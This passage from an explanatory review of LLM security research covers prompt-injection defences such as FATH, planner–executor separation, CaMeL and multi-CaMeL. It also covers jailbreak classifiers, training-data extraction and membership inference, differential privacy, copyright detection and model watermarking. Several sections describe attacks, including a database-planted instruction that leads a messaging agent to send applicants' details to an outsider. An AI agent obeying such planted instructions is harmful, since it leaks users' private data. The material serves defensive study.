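| FATH | 26–34% | 6.73 | 0% | 6.91 |

FATH was clearly the better defence on GPT-3.5, but on Llama 3 it was only slightly better than repeating the instruction, and its answers were much worse. Wang and colleagues call the loss of quality small and suggest it may come from removing the model's reasoning, but on both models FATH's answers scored lower than those of all four defences they compared it with. On a separate benchmark of simulated tool use, no attack succeeded against FATH with either model.

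The sorting instructions mattered more than the secret tags. Without them, informed attackers succeeded against GPT-3.5 in 34–56% of attempts, compared with 6–18% without the secret tags. FATH therefore depends heavily on how well the model follows instructions. Developers must also write new prompts for each application, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge takes substantial effort.

### Separating the plan from untrusted text

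The last approach Xiao presents is to limit what a model can do if it reads outside text, because that text may take control of it. Xiao's slides preview a design that Wu and colleagues published three months later. One LLM, the planner, decides what to do but receives only trusted information. A rule-based executor carries out each step, calling tools or a second LLM when needed. A security monitor sits between the planner and the executor.

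The planner writes each step in a fixed format that names the tool to use and the data it needs. It refers to the data by a placeholder, such as "the output of step 1", without necessarily seeing the contents. Before the planner can see a result, the monitor checks the result's label, trusted or untrusted. Labels follow the data through every operation:

label of an output = the least trusted label among its inputs

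If the executor adds an untrusted medical text to a trusted file of patient notes, the combined file is untrusted. The executor can still send it to the doctor the user named, but the planner cannot read it, so nothing in the file can change the recipient.

The monitor checks each item separately, which preserves some useful information. In one test, a user asks the system to read emails about budgets and notify a manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. The search finds two emails from colleagues, with budgets of $724 and $1,024, and one from a stranger with hidden instructions. The planner receives only the colleagues' emails and can still correctly decide to notify the manager.

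Wu and colleagues prove that untrusted text cannot affect the plan. If q is the user's query, π a plan, and Q₁ and Q₂ two collections of information that differ only in their untrusted parts, then

Pr(π | q, Q₁) = Pr(π | q, Q₂)

In the experiments, no attack succeeded with any of four models, whereas 28.7% of basic attacks and 44.5% of stronger ones succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4 Turbo. The absence of successful attacks was almost guaranteed, because the experiment labelled every tool output as untrusted and so hid all the attacks from the planner. It confirms that the software works as designed but provides little evidence about how well users would label their own sources.

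The security checks took less than a thousandth of the time the model needed to generate a step. With GPT-3.5, the design lowered the share of correct results from 80% to 60% on tasks with several tools but raised it from 25% to 75% on tasks with one tool. With GPT-4 Turbo, accuracy stayed the same or improved on all three benchmarks. The design is poorly suited to some requests, whichever model is used. For example, a user who wants an assistant to follow the steps in a supplier's email must first mark the supplier as trusted, which removes the protection against that supplier.

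The guarantee covers the system's actions but not the truth of its answers. In the weather example, the planner would fetch the page and have the second LLM summarise it. The hidden instruction could not add a step that sends an email, but the second LLM might include the gift-card offer in its summary. FATH is meant to catch this, so an application could reasonably use both defences.

### CaMeL and systems with several agents

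Later work has favoured this kind of separation because defences that rely on prompts or fine-tuning have generally remained vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) points out. The best-known example is CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025). One LLM reads the user's request and writes a complete program for the task. Another processes untrusted data and has no access to tools. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from.

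Wu and colleagues' planner writes one step at a time, whereas CaMeL fixes all the possible steps at the start. Untrusted data can influence which branch of the program runs but cannot add a new one. CaMeL can also check the data going into each tool. For instance, a rule might stop the program from emailing a private document to someone who has no right to read it, even if the plan includes sending an email.

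With this protection, an agent completes fewer tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under attack, while an undefended system completed 84%.

CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show that it can fail when several protected agents work together. They built a system in which one agent searched a database, another sent messages, and a third directed them both. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction hidden in the database did not affect the database agent or the directing agent, since both treated it as data. But the directing agent included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which trusted the whole request. The messaging agent therefore followed the hidden instruction and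 also sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On their extension of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two figures differ little, but the benchmark may underestimate the risk from an attacker who knows how the agents are connected. Multi-CaMeL also completed fewer tasks, although the loss tended to shrink as models improved and was modest for the strongest ones.

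### Classifiers around current models

These designs do little about jailbreaks, where the harmful request comes from the user whom the system trusts. To counter jailbreaks, providers now add classifiers, separate models that check the user's request, the main model's answer or both, and can block either. A classifier evaluates a text's meaning, so it can catch fluent requests that a perplexity filter would miss. However, it takes extra computing power and sometimes blocks legitimate work, such as a biologist's questions that resemble an attacker's. It also protects only a model that stays on the provider's servers, since anyone running downloaded weights can leave the classifier out.

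Testing of these classifiers has moved from people to automated search, as Xiao described. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe a bug bounty in which hundreds of outside participants look for jailbreaks in return for rewards. In February 2026, the company set a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all those participants combined. It declared the goal complete in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties run on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. This is encouraging for testing in one well-defined field, but finding more jailbreaks does not by itself make the classifiers better at stopping them.

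The quality of these filters has already delayed releases. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), sets out voluntary safety measures that the company had taken. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, because they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson, 2026).

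Johnson's headline refers to a different measure, a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed pretraining mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. The pause on releases has no fixed length and depends on progress with the classifiers.

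## Protecting private data and copyright

Even without an attack, a model can leak private text to users by repeating passages it memorised in training. Part III of the tutorial covers these leaks, and Part IV covers copyright.

### Membership inference and data extraction

Membership inference tests whether a given text was in a model's training data. Sun traces it to a 2008 genetics paper, which showed that published statistics about a DNA dataset can reveal whether a particular person's genome is in it. The simplest test for a language model uses perplexity, which is low when the model assigns a text a high probability. A text with unusually low perplexity is more likely to come from the training data. Confirming membership can itself be harmful. For example, if a clinic trained a model only on the records of patients with one disease, learning that a person's record was in the training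 data would reveal their diagnosis.

In membership inference, the attacker must already have the text. Training data extraction is more severe because the attacker starts without the text and recovers it word for word by querying the model. The attacker can use membership inference to pick out which of the model's outputs are probably memorised.

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues searched the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and selected the 1,800 passages that looked most like memorised text. Over 600 were verbatim training text, but this proportion does not apply to GPT-2's output as a whole. One of the copied passages gave a person's full name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. The model had memorised some passages that appeared in only one training document.

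In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT in normal use repeated training data far less often than earlier models. They then made it do so 150 times as often, and recovered over 10,000 verbatim examples for $200. Training the model to behave as a chat assistant had hidden the memorised text without removing it. The weakness was specific to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT that they tested, and they gave OpenAI 90 days to deal with it before publishing, so the figures don't show how much a current model leaks.

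Membership inference is harder than the success of extraction attacks might suggest. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that the attacks barely beat guessing in most settings. Membership is hard to infer because LLMs train on each text only a few times, among a vast number of others, and many texts outside the training data closely resemble texts in it.

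Stronger attacks do somewhat better. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many reference models for comparison, which takes a lot of compute. Their attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a test scores a random training text above a random text from outside the training data, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on LLMs only when the tester combines evidence from many documents.

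Extraction can still succeed despite these results. Carlini and colleagues observed that the model memorises a few training texts, even though training texts are not noticeably more probable than other texts on average. An audit that reports only average success could miss the few people whose details leak.

### Why removing identifiers is not enough

Deleting names, numbers and addresses before training, the obvious protection, can still leave people identifiable. Sun gives two examples. Researchers identified people in an anonymised Netflix dataset from outside knowledge of their film preferences, and newspaper stories were enough to identify patients in anonymised health records from Washington State.

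Automatic tools also miss some identifiers. In *Provably Confidential Language Modelling*, Zhao, Li and Wang (2022) planted ten made-up ID numbers in training data, 20 times each, and masked them with tools of varying accuracy. Perfect masking protected the numbers, but the model's memorisation of them rose sharply once the tool missed some.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits the effect of every record, so nobody has to decide which records are sensitive. Let M be a randomised training procedure, and let D and D′ be datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

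P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ allows for a small probability that the protection fails. The standard way to train a neural network under this rule is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. Each training step works as follows:

1. The developer takes a random batch of examples and calculates a separate gradient for each one.
2. Any gradient longer than a fixed limit is shortened to that limit (clipping), so no single example can change the model much.
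3. The developer adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to the total.
4. The noisy total updates the model's weights.

The developer then calculates ε for the whole run from the privacy loss at each step. The method slows training and usually makes the model less accurate, especially on patterns that appear in only a few training examples.

*Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy* (Yue, Inan and colleagues, 2022) uses ε = 4. Since e⁴ is about 55, a result that has a 1% chance without a person's record could have a chance of up to about 55% with it. An attacker who thought the record was equally likely to be in or out of the data could, in the worst case, become 98% sure which was true. This formal guarantee is weak, but some real uses have weaker ones. The paper cites an ε of 13.64 for US population data, which allows one probability to be about 840,000 times the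 other.

### Confidentially redacted training

Differential privacy treats all sentences alike, although most of an email may contain nothing confidential. It also protects one record at a time, while the same phone number may appear in many. Zhao and colleagues designed confidentially redacted training to address both problems. Its aim is narrower: nobody should be able to tell from the model whether it trained on a secret or on a blank mask in its place. The method has four steps:

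1. A program replaces repeated sentences with a mask, keeping only the first copy.
2. A labelling tool masks the confidential details it finds.
3. A second, more cautious tool looks for sentences that might still contain a secret. These go into a private set, along with every sentence that contains a mask. The rest form a public set.
4. The developer alternates between ordinary training on the public set and DP-SGD on the private set.

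If the labelling tool misses a share γ of the secrets, the protection for a randomly chosen secret improves from ε to

ε′ = log(1 + γ(e^ε − 1))

With ε = 4 and a tool that misses 10% of secrets, ε′ is about 1.85, and the worst-case ratio falls from 55 to about 6. The lower figure is an average, and the ratio is still 55 for a secret the tool missed.

The cautious tool matters even more, because its miss rate adds directly to δ. If it missed 1% of secrets, δ would be at least 0.01, whereas Yue and colleagues' δ was about 1 in 27 million. A developer without a very reliable tool can put every sentence in the private set, but then loses the benefit of training normally on harmless text.

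In tests on two dialogue datasets, GPT-2 models trained this way showed almost no memorisation of the planted numbers. Membership inference was right about half the time, no better than guessing, and the models predicted text almost as well as one trained without protection. Both datasets were small, and one consisted of simulated conversations built from templates, where secrets are unusually easy to find.

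### Synthetic text from a private model

A company may want to analyse customer feedback without letting every team read it. Yue and colleagues fine-tune a language model on the private text with DP-SGD, then use it to generate synthetic text of the same kind. Anything computed from a differentially private result keeps the same guarantee. The company can therefore share the synthetic text and train any number of models on it with no further privacy loss.

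Yue and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on 1.9 million Yelp reviews, labelled by star rating and type of business. They then generated 100,000 synthetic reviews, trained classifiers on them and tested the classifiers on real reviews.

| Training data for the classifier | Accuracy on business category | Accuracy on star rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 0.7752 | 0.7334 |
| Synthetic, without privacy | 0.7576 | 0.7090 |
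| Synthetic, ε = 4 | 0.7568 | 0.6936 |

For business categories, accuracy fell slightly, and nearly all of the drop came from using synthetic text rather than from adding privacy protection. A harder test used a million pieces of feedback on Microsoft products. On an attribute with 45 possible values, accuracy fell from 0.716 with the original data to 0.558 with synthetic text generated without privacy protection and 0.536 with it. Synthetic text is evidently a poor substitute for original data when there are many categories and few examples of each.

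To test for leaks, Yue and colleagues planted five made-up secrets, such as a phone number and a street address, in the training reviews. They ranked each secret among 10,000 similar candidates by the probability the model assigned to it, with rank 1 the most probable.

| Copies of each secret | Leaked without privacy | Leaked at ε = 4 | Average rank without privacy | Average rank at ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
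| 1 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1,017 | 3,926 |
| 10 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 | 3,320 |
| 100 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 | 969 |

Sun's slides report that four of five secrets leaked from the unprotected model and none from the protected one, but this is true only for secrets repeated 100 times. With fewer copies, neither model leaked any. The ranks are more informative because they show that the unprotected model had clearly memorised the secrets after ten copies, although none appeared in the text it generated.

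The protection in this test was much better than the formula guarantees. The ratio of 55 applies to one record. For 100 copies the exponent grows to 400, and the resulting bound rules out practically nothing. But the test used only five secrets and one way of generating text, which is not enough to show that a determined attacker would fail. The repeated secrets had an average rank of 969 under the private model, compared with about 5,000 by chance, which suggests that the model had still learned something about them.

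The privacy protection also removed harmless information. Yue and colleagues added 1,000 differently worded reviews that mentioned Van Gogh paintings in a restaurant, which made up 0.053% of the training data. Text on this subject made up 0.194% of the synthetic data without the protection and only 0.001% with it. A company that used this method to find complaints could miss a fault that affected a thousand customers.

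*Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer approach that avoids fine-tuning. The method shows the private text to an existing model and adds the protection as the model selects each token. Earlier methods of this kind produced fewer than ten examples at a reasonable level of privacy, while this one produces thousands.

### Training a whole model privately

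Yue and colleagues' guarantee covers the reviews but not the web pages used to pretrain GPT-2. *VaultGemma* (2025) warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security. It presents a one-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family that was trained with differential privacy from the start of pretraining. The model still performs worse than comparable models trained without differential privacy.

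Some of the loss is in factual accuracy. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured FactScore, the percentage of a text's claims that a reference source supports. VaultGemma averaged 43.2% on AI topics and 39.5% on science, compared with 51.9% and 50.4% for the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma trained on the data mixture of the older Gemma 2. On science, VaultGemma scored only slightly higher than the largest GPT-2, which averaged 39.1%.

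### Privacy depends on context

Sun ends with a more basic objection, that neither redaction nor differential privacy takes account of context. Brown, Lee and colleagues argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) that to preserve privacy, a model must reveal a secret only in the right contexts and to the right people.

In one example, Alice messages Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks her about custody of the children and later tells Charlie the news. A redaction tool might delete Alice's message, but it would also have to recognise that Bob's question about custody reveals the divorce. Deleting everything Alice wrote would still leave Bob's message to Charlie.

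Differential privacy is hard to apply to the same example because someone must first define a record. If a record is one message, the guarantee weakens as more messages mention the divorce. If a record is everything one person wrote, Alice's secret is still in Bob's and Charlie's records. Revealing a secret can still do harm when many people already know it. Over 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers for a year before publication.

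Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly meant for public use. That would rule out most private messages and many web pages, since people post things online for a small audience or to expose someone else. Their objection to differential privacy is strongest for conversations and weaker where one record holds nearly everything the dataset contains about a person, as in some medical databases. In those cases, differential privacy gives a guarantee that patients could reasonably value.

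### Detecting copyrighted books in training data

An author who suspects that a company trained a model on their book can rarely check the training data, so they have to test the model instead. Li presents two methods for doing this.

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) describes Min-K% Prob, a method for testing whether a model was trained on a given passage. The tester takes the k% of tokens in the passage with the lowest probabilities and averages their log-probabilities. A high average suggests that the model was trained on the passage, since an unfamiliar text usually contains some tokens with very low probabilities. The method needs token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

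*DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model was trained on a book using only the model's answers. The tester shows the model a passage from the book with three paraphrases and asks which is the original. Models tend to favour certain answer positions, so the tester repeats the question in all 24 possible orders. Thirty passages give 720 answers, and the tester compares the share of correct ones with the model's results on books published after its training.

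Li, a co-author of the method, reports these average AUCs for telling 105 older books from 60 published in 2023:

| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| DE-COP | 0.921 |
| Lowercase | 0.900 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.840 |
| Perplexity | 0.820 |

The slides highlight DE-COP's 9.6% improvement over Min-K% Prob. The lowercase method, which only compares a passage's perplexity with that of the same passage in lowercase, comes much closer to DE-COP on average. But the average across all five models is slightly unfair to DE-COP, because Duarte and colleagues ran it on only 70 books for GPT-3 due to the cost. On the other four models, DE-COP averages 0.935 and the lowercase method 0.886.

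A more serious problem is that all the suspect books are older than all the clean ones, so a test might appear to detect membership when it is only picking up differences in language or subject matter. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) found this weakness in other evaluation datasets, where simple tests that never queried the model could separate members from non-members. It concludes that leading membership tests cannot be relied on to detect copyrighted text.

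Duarte and colleagues offer two checks. In the first, ten people answered the same questions. They were right only 34% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and did better on the new books than on the old. This makes it less likely that the older passages were easier to recognise, but a language model may detect patterns that people do not. The second check used scientific papers, which developers commonly include in training data. It also compared papers from before 2022 with those from 2023, so it has the same flaw. A better test would split similar books at random and use only one half for training.

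Many of the suspect books were also bestsellers, so a model could have learned passages from reviews and quotations without training on the books themselves. A high DE-COP score is a good reason to ask a developer for its records, but it does not prove that the developer copied the book.

*Copyright Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises DE-COP for taking about 590 seconds per book on Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. An author checking one book can easily wait ten minutes, but a large audit of 100,000 books, checked one after another, would take almost two years.

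### Watermarks that reveal a copied model

Li's second topic is model extraction, in which someone sends many queries to a company's model and trains their own model on the answers. The company cannot easily tell this person from other customers, but it can watermark the answers with a hidden statistical signal that the copied model will learn.

Early watermarks replaced certain words with chosen synonyms. A copier can defeat them by swapping synonyms at random. *CATER* (He, 2022) made the replacements depend on grammatical context, so that even someone who knew the method could not identify the marked words from their frequencies. But a copier who replaces synonyms throughout the text does not need to know which words are marked.

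GINSEW, which Zhao, Wang and Li (2023), in *Protecting Language Generation Models via Invisible Watermarking*, introduced, changes the model's probabilities instead:

1. The owner secretly divides the vocabulary at random into two equal groups.
2. For each query, a secret key converts part of the input into a number t between 0 and 1.
3. The model raises or lowers the total probability Q of the first group according to a wave: new Q = (Q + w(1 + cos(f × t))) ÷ (1 + 2w). Here f is the secret frequency and w the strength of the watermark.
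4. To test a suspect model, the owner sends it queries, plots the first group's probability against t, and uses a form of Fourier analysis to look for a wave of frequency f.

With w = 0.2, the value used in the main experiments, a group whose probability would otherwise be 50% varies between about 36% and 64%. Each answer looks normal on its own, but the wave appears across many queries. A model trained on other data should not show this wave.

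Zhao and colleagues tested this on translation and writing story endings. In each test, they ranked 20 copied models and 30 independent ones by signal strength. A score of 100 means every copy ranked above every independent model, and a random order would score about 40.

| Watermark | Before synonym swapping | After synonym swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed synonyms | 100 | 60–63 |
| CATER | 76–83 | 63–69 |
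| GINSEW | 100 | 87–93 |

The effect on quality was small. On one translation benchmark, the score fell from 34.6 to 34.2.

Swapping synonyms is a mild attack, and it targets competing methods rather than GINSEW. A copier could change far more of the words that carry the signal by having another model rewrite every answer before training. The copier can also dilute the watermark by mixing in other data. Detection remained strong when at least half of the training data was watermarked, but weakened below that. Very small copied models were also harder to detect, with scores of 64 and 54 for a two-layer model.

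The experiments used small, specialised models, so they provide little evidence about a chatbot that handles requests as varied as poems and code. The standard test also requires the suspect model's token probabilities, which its owner may refuse to reveal. Zhao and colleagues found a weaker but visible signal in one test that used only the text. They otherwise assume that an arbitrator, such as a law enforcement agency, can inspect both models.
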